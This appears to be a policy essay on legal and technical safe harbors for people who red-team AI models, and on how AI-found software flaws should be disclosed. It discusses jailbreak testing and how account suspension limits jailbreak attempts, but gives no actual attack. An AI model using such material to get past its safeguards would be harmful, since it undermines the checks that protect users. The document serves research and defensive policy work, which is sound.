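A company that offers a legal safe harbor can still close a researcher's account. A promise not to do that is called a technical safe harbor. For much ordinary software, the legal promise is the important one, because researchers have their own copy of the software. For example, curl's maintainers could not have removed the source code from Jay Satiro's computer, even if they had ignored his report.

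Researchers usually need an account to reach a hosted model, so a suspension can stop their testing. They cannot study the model from outside instead. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that a chatbot's answers, unlike posts on many social networks, are not public. A suspension may also stop their other projects that depend on the same model.

Ordinary websites can also close accounts, so this is a difference of degree. GitHub gives researchers in its bounty programme a limited exemption from certain site policies. But a researcher locked out of GitHub can still look for flaws in many other programs, while one who studies a particular chatbot has no substitute for it.

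Suspension also costs a company much less than a lawsuit, which requires lawyers and attracts publicity. It deters honest people more than criminals. In a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the researchers who wrote the paper warned that honest researchers would avoid investigating flaws that malicious users were already exploiting.

### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

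Longpre and his 22 co-authors asked AI developers to offer both kinds of safe harbor. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Several developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The legal safe harbors it found mostly covered conventional security research, such as testing for unauthorized access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to some research on model safety after it saw a draft of the paper. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process for users they had penalized.

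Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue or threaten anyone who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, give up any claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would state that the work was done in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the developer not be the only judge of good faith.

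The technical safe harbor would commit the developer to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any it suspended by mistake. The developer could not restrict research simply because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

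One paper suggested that developers let universities, non-profits or public bodies decide who is a genuine researcher. Each organisation would get its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's requests. It would choose which researchers could use them and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The paper acknowledged that a developer could undermine the arrangement by choosing very few partners or excluding its critics.

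A developer that wanted to keep control could use registration and appeals instead. The researcher with the Zulu questions would register their name, institution, API key, topic and timetable in advance. If the filter flagged the account, the developer's staff would check whether the questions matched the registered plan, whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution and whether they had followed the disclosure rules. If the developer suspended the account anyway, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

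This procedure would help university researchers most. The paper criticises companies for favouring people with good connections, but the affiliation check would probably exclude an artist without an institution. A recognised non-profit could solve this by sponsoring unaffiliated researchers, if it were willing to take responsibility for them.

### HackerOne's standard terms

In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard legal promise for AI research that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said this was because the Justice Department's policy on security research, though it had reassured researchers, did not necessarily apply to all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

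HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares good-faith AI research to be authorized activity. A company that adopts it exempts that research "on a limited basis" from conflicting terms of service and usage policies. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for getting past technical protections on the system. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will confirm that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information.

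The promise covers research "reported to us while this program is active", so a researcher who asks 500 questions and finds nothing might be wise to report that too.

The definition of good faith resembles the Justice Department's but is wider. It covers tests for an "unintended outcome" as well as for flaws and vulnerabilities, and it drops the requirement that the researcher act "solely" for those purposes. Researchers must still use the results primarily for the security or safety of the AI system or its users. Like the section 1201 exemption, this requirement could exclude someone who tests a hiring tool for discrimination, because the tool's user is the employer, not the job applicants it harms. HackerOne's examples of possible bad faith include withholding findings until the company pays and copying a system to build a competing product.

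Like other safe harbors, the statement binds only the company that adopts it and covers only systems the company owns or controls. If an airline adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, the airline can authorize tests of its own instructions and tools, but it cannot authorize tests of the model on the developer's behalf.

Adoption is also optional. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance explains that administrators have to switch on the AI version, and that doing so does not open more systems to testing. The guidance recommends that companies never decide alone what counts as good faith and never withdraw protection retroactively, but the statement itself does not name anyone to settle disputes.

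It also does not mention account suspension. An automatic filter would still lock a researcher out before they could reasonably argue that a company which has waived its usage policy cannot suspend someone for breaking it.

### What developers' own terms cover

Developers often change their terms, and the protections in this table date from different years. OpenAI, Meta and Cohere may have changed their terms since Longpre and colleagues reviewed them.

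| Terms | Legal promise for research on software flaws | Legal promise for tests of a model's behaviour | Protection against suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy, February 2025 | Yes, if Anthropic decides that the research was in good faith | None | None |
| OpenAI's terms, early 2024 | Yes | Some model-safety research, with unclear limits | An appeals process |
| Meta's terms, early 2024 | Yes, at Meta's discretion | Only privacy and security flaws in Llama 2, such as leaks of training data | No appeals process, though researchers could download the model |
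| Cohere's terms, early 2024 | None | None, though Cohere allowed stress tests if researchers reported harmful output | No appeals process |
| HackerOne's AI statement, 2026 | Yes, for flaws in an adopter's AI systems | Yes | None stated |

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* does not cover adversarial testing of models or complaints about the content of their answers. Anthropic still welcomes reports of jailbreaks and gives a separate email address for them. A researcher can therefore report a jailbreak without any promise that the company will tolerate the testing that found it.

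For conventional flaws, the policy promises researchers more. Anthropic acknowledges reports within three business days, applies the old version of the policy to flaws disclosed before a change, and will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules. But it still makes the final decision on good faith, as it did when Longpre and colleagues criticised it in 2024.

HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but a company can use HackerOne's services without adopting the AI statement. Older companies can also leave some AI research unprotected. IBM (2025) protects research into security flaws and vulnerabilities, which may not include research into biased or dangerous answers.

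### Access for approved security professionals

Developers have put more effort into programmes that reduce refusals for people they have vetted. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which verified individuals' identities automatically. Two months later, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI added further tiers while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Both companies now use tiered access. OpenAI's current programme is Daybreak, and Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October.

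| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity, a description of the work and, for organisations, security controls; target of two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of expertise and stricter security controls; target of two weeks, but currently slower |
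| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | A detailed review with the US government; no target |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities, checking patches | Identity, intended use and risk |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Advanced authorized testing, controlled vulnerability research | OpenAI's approval, with a separate one for GPT-6 Cyber |

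An independent researcher can therefore join only the lowest tier of either programme, apart from rare exceptions at OpenAI. Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes its powerful Mythos models, according to the company's *Cyber Verification Program*. In OpenAI's lowest tier, Daybreak Blue, some models refuse fewer requests, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Daybreak Red.

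Anthropic's tiers also separate confirming a vulnerability from developing an exploit. That line may be hard to apply, because many bounty programmes require a working demonstration before they accept a report. A company's testing team can apply for Red Team Access if it needs to write such a demonstration, but a bounty hunter working alone cannot.

Neither programme gives safe harbor to people who test the model itself. Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards and still applies its usage policy in full, so approval would not help the researcher with the poison questions. Both companies also restrict which systems users can test. OpenAI requires people to own a system or have explicit permission to test it, so a researcher in Belgium could meet the terms of the country's exemption for uninvited research and still break OpenAI's rules.

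Anthropic normally retains approved users' data to watch for misuse, so it may hold details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

These terms are probably acceptable for someone who needs help with ordinary defensive work. Two days is a short wait, and an identity check is easier to satisfy than a requirement to belong to a university. Open testing, where anyone can start without approval, is still better for finding problems the developer did not expect, because researchers don't have to describe their project beforehand.

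### Could criminals pose as researchers?

The main objection to safe harbors is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues offer two answers, judging people's conduct afterwards and vetting them beforehand.

Judging researchers' conduct afterwards works well for a legal safe harbor, as it does for a legal defence, because lawsuits come after the conduct and the company can still sue anyone who has broken its rules.

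It works less well for a technical safe harbor, because a court cannot undo the disclosure once somebody has learned how to build a weapon. Suspension also limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Someone who loses their account after three tries at a jailbreak with a 2 per cent success rate has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through. A promise never to suspend self-declared researchers would remove a useful defence.

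Vetting users beforehand reduces this risk because only approved people get the extra attempts. It cannot eliminate the risk, since a criminal may use a stolen identity or work for a respectable company, and proof of identity does not show what someone will do with an exploit. But an approved user is easier to trace than an anonymous one, and their institution has a reputation to lose.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many impostors either approach would let through. Longpre and colleagues called for more empirical work on the trade-off. Developers could help by publishing how many approved accounts they later removed for abuse and how many suspensions they reversed on appeal.

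Until then, the checks should depend on what a successful test would produce. An impostor gains little from a test for racial bias or false medical advice, so the developer can let researchers start without approval and review the account if its filter flags a request. If a successful test would produce a working attack on a power grid, researchers should need approval before they start. The poison study is closer to the power grid case, but the researcher could reduce the danger by using a harmless substitute or by having an approved laboratory run the most dangerous questions.

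A technical safe harbor can also let researchers keep their accounts without switching off the model's refusals or any other safeguard. An impostor would get more attempts, but not the more permissive model that approved users get through Daybreak or Anthropic's programme.

### When the company chooses its testers

Another problem arises when the company under test does the vetting, because even excellent researchers may then investigate only what the company asks them to. OpenAI, for instance, runs a network of outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. According to CyberScoop, the company selects the members, commissions their work and decides who gets each assignment. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

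Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to join its programmes. Some applicants received no reply. This does not prove favouritism, but favouritism is hard to disprove when a company gives no reasons for its decisions. Researchers who need the company's approval again next year may also choose safer topics or soften their conclusions, even if nobody asks them to.

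The conflict is smaller in the cybersecurity programmes, because Anthropic has little reason to hide a flaw that an approved user finds in curl. It has a much stronger reason to keep out someone who wants to show that Claude's safeguards fail, and its programme does not offer that person anything.

Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access, such as a recent CVE credit or a testing accreditation, so a rejected firm can at least compare itself with the list. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision. Neither programme's public rules include an appeal to an independent reviewer, though Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

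Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation for Anthropic's top tier, CNA reported. The government may catch a dangerous applicant that Anthropic misses, but it also has its own interests, including keeping some security flaws secret for intelligence work. A university or non-profit that did not depend on the developer for money would be a better gatekeeper for research that might embarrass the developer.

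### What the state bills would change

State legislatures could require developers to protect researchers, but so far they have not. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) analysed ten bills from seven states on the most advanced AI models. Four had become law by then, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills mostly require large developers to publish safety plans, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the ten creates an offence or liability for security researchers or gives them a safe harbor.

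Disclose.io, which campaigns for researchers, nevertheless thinks the bills could make models refuse more of researchers' requests. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse when it cannot tell an authorized test from a crime. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that developers were already refusing such requests before the bills were drafted.

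The inference is plausible but untested. The bills that mention cyberattacks cover disasters that kill or seriously injure dozens of people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, and no normal penetration test does harm on that scale. Disclose.io replies that developers will restrict any capability that might contribute to such a disaster, including its harmless uses. Someone could test the inference by sending models the same set of authorized requests before and after a law takes effect. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether a change came from the law, a new model or a recent attack.

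Differences in the bills' wording matter to researchers. A Michigan bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention whether the target's owner gave permission. California's law and several similar measures cover a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. That wording excludes a test that a person directs step by step, but it may not exclude an AI agent that scans a client's network overnight with the client's consent.

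Connecticut's law avoids this problem by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized penetration test is therefore not a cyberattack, even if an agent runs it. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states, but points out that it is not a safe harbor. The developer does not have to count the test as a cyberattack risk, but it can still refuse the request or suspend the tester.

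The definition also does not help a finder who lacks permission, and a model usually cannot tell whether a user has permission. Legislators could address part of this problem by stating that a developer does not breach its safety duties when it helps a user who has shown written authorization from the target's owner.

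## How long a flaw should stay secret

A finder who has tested a system lawfully and reported a flaw still has to decide when to tell everyone else. Publishing before a fix exists gives attackers details they can use, but waiting leaves people unaware of a flaw that attackers may discover and exploit on their own. For years many research teams gave vendors 90 days. In November 2026 Google and Anthropic announced that they would cut this to 30 days for serious flaws, though on different schedules.

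### Three positions on disclosure

Non-disclosure means the public never learns the details of a flaw. The finder may tell nobody, or may tell the vendor and let it repair the flaw quietly. Rescorla's argument supports this, because announcements teach attackers about flaws they might never have found. But a vendor has little reason to hurry if nobody outside will notice that it has done nothing. Customers who don't know that an update fixes a serious flaw may also put off installing it.

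Under full disclosure, the finder gives everybody the details at once. Google (2010) summarised the case for it: attackers may already be exploiting the flaw, so users need to protect themselves immediately, and publicity pressures the vendor to fix it quickly. But attackers who had never heard of the flaw learn of it too, and some users can protect themselves only by switching the product off.

Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor a head start, so that users can have a fix before most attackers know about the flaw. In its post, Google called this "responsible disclosure", a name that suggests the alternatives are irresponsible, but conceded that specialists had not agreed on which policy was safer for users.

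The finder and vendor still have to agree on who chooses the publication date. Google's researchers let vendors choose for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, therefore set vendors a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish the flaw even if there was no fix.

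A finder can also reveal that a flaw exists without describing it. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. The team had previously argued that attackers gain almost nothing from such a notice, since all complex software has vulnerabilities. This argument was more plausible when an expert needed several months to search a program. OpenAI now warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026).

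### What a deadline does

A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and it limits the time in which attackers may know something that users don't.

There is fairly good evidence that vendors hurry to meet deadlines. Between February 2015, when Project Zero introduced a 14-day grace period, and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 reports with a 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 without a fix. One vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its updates. These are the team's own figures, and the vendors might have improved anyway, but the difference from the earlier six-month waits is large.

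How much secrecy a deadline saves depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw. If the chance of rediscovery in a year is *a* and the rate stays constant, the chance within *t* days is:

1 − (1 − a)^(t/365)

| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 20% a month | 20% | 36% | 49% |

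The lowest rate is close to RAND's 2017 estimate. The highest is only an illustration, because nobody has published a monthly rate for 2026. Real rates vary over time, and RAND's figure for 90 days was somewhat lower than the formula gives.

Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery for every 100 flaws at the lowest rediscovery rate, and 29 at a rate of 20 per cent a month. A shorter deadline can therefore be important for a program that thousands of people are searching with the same tools, but nearly pointless for an obscure one.

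### When a shorter deadline does harm

The table doesn't show what happens when a vendor misses the deadline. Suppose a vendor has 100 flaws to fix. With a 90-day deadline, it fixes them all on day 90. With a 30-day deadline, it fixes 90 flaws on day 30 and the other ten on day 60, so attackers can read about those ten for a month before a fix exists.

We can compare the two by adding up, over all 100 flaws, the days on which attackers know of a flaw and users can't get a fix. Attackers may know of a flaw because they rediscovered it in secret or because the finder published it.

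| Assumed rate of rediscovery | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | About 65 days | About 307 days |
| 20% a year | About 243 days | About 327 days |
| 20% a month | About 2,439 days | About 611 days |

The ten late fixes account for 300 of the days in the last column. At the lowest rate, those ten do far more harm than the shorter deadline prevents. At 20 per cent a year, the two deadlines do equal harm when the vendor is late with about seven fixes, so the better choice depends on whether the vendor can finish fixes on time. At 20 per cent a month, the shorter deadline is clearly better.

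A flaw usually does more damage per day after publication than during secret exploitation, because every attacker can then use it. But at 20 per cent a month, the daily damage after publication would have to be about seven times as high before the 90-day deadline became the better choice.

All of this assumes that vendors work faster when the deadline is shorter. If a vendor needs 60 days regardless of the deadline, a 30-day deadline exposes every flaw publicly for an extra month without producing a fix any sooner. Deadlines help most with vendors that could fix flaws sooner but have put other work first.

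Project Zero used to play down the harm from publishing an unfixed flaw. Its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and the team argued that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw instead. A fix also tended to follow soon after a missed deadline. These arguments were persuasive when exploits took a lot of work to write. But the team now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately, and a detailed report should help them at least as much. Language models have therefore made secrecy less reliable and publication more dangerous. The case for shorter deadlines depends on whether they have also helped vendors fix flaws faster.

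### The policies of November 2026

Until November, Project Zero followed a 90+30 rule. Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if they did, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gave the example of a flaw patched on day 47, with details published on day 77. A patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113.

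On 13 November the team replaced this with "Full X", under which it publishes X days after the report whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In the team's examples, both flaws would now become public on day 90. Users of the faster vendor's product would get 43 days to install the patch instead of 30, and users of the slower vendor's would get seven. Each day sooner that a vendor ships a patch gives its users another day to install it. With a 30-day limit, however, users would get only ten days even if the vendor shipped on day 20.

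Project Zero had a similar policy in 2020, when it waited a full 90 days by default regardless of when the vendor fixed the bug, as Security Magazine reported. It added the extra month the following year. Other research teams have tended to copy its rules, so the latest change may well spread. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* mentions Facebook's researchers as one example.

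| Policy | Deadline | If the vendor fixes the flaw earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days | Details still appear on day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | Details still appear on day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | Details still appear on day 30 |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Full technical details generally appear 30 days after the patch |
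| OpenAI, 2025 | None | Details usually appear once the vendor agrees |
| Google's bounty for its own products, for reports from 1 December 2026 | None | Google publishes highly rewarded reports at least 30 days after the fix |

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* gives the team's reasons. Language models make attackers more likely to find a flaw during the embargo, the period when everyone who knows of it has agreed to keep it secret. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, so the extra month gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with each vendor about whether a bug counts as fixed, which sometimes took several rounds of messages.

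Project Zero kept three exceptions. Flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day deadline, the team may publish if someone else has already revealed the details, and a vendor may ask it to publish. IT之家's *应对 AI 漏洞挖掘挑战* (2026), a Chinese report on the change, notes that publication need not wait for the full period in all three cases. Hardware makers may occasionally get longer. Google gave processor makers 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in chip design, but by July 2025 it had extended only ten deadlines in 2,103 cases.

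Anthropic's rules are more flexible. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days, with seven more on request. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, the company tries an outside coordinator. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* reports that the company will also negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws in the standards behind internet protocols.

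Anthropic's policy is confusing about when details of a flaw become public. The company aims to share details publicly with defenders at the deadline or once a patch is out, whichever comes first, but it generally waits 30 days after a patch to publish full technical details. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, criticised the same tension in the previous version. Anthropic probably means to outline the flaw first and explain it fully later. A clearer statement would help maintainers plan their releases.

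Garrity also found in June 2026 that Anthropic had not published ten findings that were past its own 90-day deadline. In November the company was still withholding overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have spared users some attacks, but vendors that see a deadline pass without publication have less reason to meet the next one.

OpenAI decided against deadlines in June 2025. It reasoned in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take maintainers longer to fix properly. Anthropic later made a similar forecast but concluded that maintainers should get less time, because other people's models would find the same bugs.

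OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) normally lets the company publish a flaw only with the vendor's explicit permission. OpenAI may publish without permission if, for instance, attackers are exploiting the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond or the company thinks the public interest requires it. It may also tell national response teams without the vendor's consent. These exceptions would let OpenAI publish almost any neglected flaw, but they put less pressure on the vendor than a set publication date would, because the vendor can't tell in advance when OpenAI will publish. In October 2026 OpenAI asked maintainers and researchers how long disclosure windows should be, which suggests that it is reconsidering the question.

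Google's bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws in Google's products. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announced that the programme will automatically publish reports that earned at least 10,000 dollars, once 30 days have passed since the fix and seven days since the reward. Finders can remain anonymous and propose edits, and reports from special events on unreleased products stay private. Other researchers can learn from the published reports, but the rule puts no pressure on Google to fix anything, because the 30 days start only after the fix.

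### Should severity change the date?

Anthropic gives maintainers 15 more days for less serious flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a disclosure date. Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity affects the damage to users but not the chance that attackers will find it.

This claim is slightly too strong, since attackers have more reason to look for a flaw that gives them control of a machine than for one that only crashes it. But if a severe flaw does ten times as much damage as a minor one, it does so whether attackers exploit it in secret or after publication. Both totals in the example of the 100 flaws then grow tenfold, and the better deadline stays the same.

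Severity matters more when a vendor can't fix everything at once. A maintainer with 40 reports and one free weekend should start with the most dangerous, and identical deadlines don't help them choose. Project Zero avoids much of this problem because it files only bugs it considers substantially severe. Anthropic sends maintainers a much wider range of bugs, so it has more reason than Project Zero to use two deadlines.

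Anthropic's approach requires someone to decide how severe each flaw is. The company generally accepts the maintainer's view, which is sensible because, as Garrity noted, it has admitted that Claude overestimated severity compared with human reviewers. But this lets a busy maintainer gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate. Vendors dealing with Project Zero can't gain time this way.

### Do secrets still keep?

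Both organisations assume that other people now find the same flaws quickly. The best published measurement comes from Google's bounty programme, which receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. But Google did not publish the total number of reports, so readers can't use this figure to calculate the chance that someone else has also found a particular flaw. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Anthropic as reporting "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but Anthropic doesn't give the rate.

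The rest is mostly anecdote, though some of it is striking. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* collects several examples from Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at the internet company Cloudflare. In April 2026 he reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet, which matters because the number of duplicate reports leaves out anyone who didn't tell the vendor.

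Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, also independently found the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. Calif used an OpenAI model. Garrity noticed that several flaws in Anthropic's ledger seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them, and that another company, AISLE, had supplied a fix for one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report.

Embargoes have failed too. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches together. Within hours, others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Five days was already too long, so neither a longer embargo nor a 30-day deadline would have helped.

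Patches can also reveal the flaws they fix. Anand downloaded the changes in a React security update and, with a language model's help, had a working exploit 30 minutes later. Anand is an experienced researcher and React's source code is public, so this doesn't show that every attacker can exploit every patch. But Project Zero had long treated a public source-code patch as equivalent to disclosure, even before language models made it easier to compare the old and new code. Google Cloud has also observed groups linked to China getting better at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with one another.

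There is less evidence about attackers using AI to find new flaws. TechRadar's *This is the tip of the iceberg* describes what Google's threat analysts considered the first recorded case, in which criminals used a model to find and exploit an unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication. In November the analysts found an exposed server with a framework an attacker had built for similar work. These cases show that attackers have the tools, but not how many of the flaws now under embargo attackers have found.

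Maintainers might also leak flaws through their own use of AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message that Jeremy Stanley sent to a security mailing list in April, describing "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports. Maintainers were also using language models to write fixes and advisories. Stanley wrote that AI companies are known to train on users' prompts and the models' answers. He presumed that this makes it easier for other users to find the same flaw later, and asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk.

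The evidence makes a rate of 5.7 per cent a year hard to believe for flaws that commonly available models can find in popular software. It does not establish a rate of 20 per cent a month, and older estimates may still be about right for flaws that need special equipment or rare knowledge to find.

Anthropic could help settle the question with its public ledger, which lists a hash for each finding and had 7,349 entries by 2 November. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If Anthropic also recorded when each maintainer first heard of the flaw from somebody else, researchers could calculate how many flaws had a second finder within 30, 60 and 90 days.

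### Objections from the people who write the fixes

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. They worried mainly that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. The team partly accepted this, which is why the 30-day limit doesn't start until 2028. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that the objection was fair, "but the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline." His argument depends on attackers finding most of the flaws, which remains uncertain.

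The vendors also warned that they might have to fix Project Zero's reports before more severe ones from other people. The team had already heard that some vendors did this under the 90-day rule. It replied that more finders should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to judge all reports by their impact. That would stop vendors from favouring Project Zero, but a vendor facing 30-day deadlines from every finder would still have the same number of engineers.

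Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug the team reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. This is the strongest evidence that a 30-day deadline is achievable, but it is unclear how much a shorter deadline would add for projects that already meet it.

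The figures on Anthropic's dashboard are much less encouraging. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. Maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the reports. Many reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone straight to maintainers without outside review, so some of those may be wrong. Still, the contrast suggests that volunteers can deal with a few well-prepared reports quickly but not a long queue of them.

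If even a quarter of the serious flaws in such a queue missed a 30-day deadline, publication would expose users to many more unfixed flaws than in the example above. To reduce this danger, Anthropic agrees on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch, includes a suggested patch where it can, and does not apply the new deadlines to AI findings that no human has reviewed. The agreed pace probably matters most, because it keeps a maintainer from having dozens of deadlines in the same week.

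Haste can also make fixes worse. IlSoftware.it's *Google Project Zero cambia le regole* reports that some vendors have this concern, and Project Zero's experience supports it, since on several occasions a vendor's initial patch was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. A bad patch is especially dangerous now because attackers can read it to find the flaw it failed to close. OpenAI suggests using its strongest models to look for ways around a patch before release. This should catch some mistakes, but somebody has to check the model's findings within the same 30 days.

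A patch protects users only once they install it. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. A hospital that has to test each update before it reaches medical equipment can't do that. Project Zero wants vendors to protect such customers in other ways, for example by temporarily disabling the affected part of a program. For old versions that no longer receive updates, vendors may have no protection to offer, and publishing the flaw then only adds to the danger.

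### Who hears before the public

A finder can also tell some people earlier than others. A company that runs websites for thousands of customers might need several days to test a temporary defence, and it can't start before the public announcement if that is how it learns of the flaw.

Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports this way. In its experience, wider sharing led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that know. If each has a 1 per cent chance of letting the secret out, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five organisations and about 39 per cent with 50.

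OpenAI's plan of October 2026, which grew out of a two-month response to the PHP flaws, accepts more of this risk. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix. They then tell selected distributors, hosting companies and security firms, involve governments, tell more organizations once the fix is settled, and help operators after the public release. The choice of early recipients depends on how many people they protect, how long they need and whether they can keep a secret, and the maintainers make the final decision. This process seems reasonable for a flaw in PHP, where hosting companies can protect many site owners at once, but excessive for a flaw in a program that updates itself overnight.

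The US government now has a larger role in this work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI. The White House set it up under Executive Order 14409, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it. According to Mondaq, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle collects and validates their reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws need attention first. It passes the results to vendors through VINCE, the disclosure platform run by the same university institute as CERT/CC. Finders still submit ordinary reports directly through VINCE.

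A clearinghouse could save maintainers a great deal of work. If eleven people report the same flaw to it, the vendor needs to read only one report. It can also help laboratories avoid scanning the same project. But companies may hesitate to take part for legal reasons. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information on cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and it may not cover everything Gold Eagle does.

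The greater worry is that a government could use a collection of confirmed, unfixed flaws for spying or military hacking. The Department of War has both the ability and the motive to do this, and US officials already hold back some flaws for intelligence work. Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to speed up repairs, and no public evidence shows that anyone has diverted a report. But the temptation to divert reports will grow with the collection, and so will the collection's value to a foreign government that steals it.

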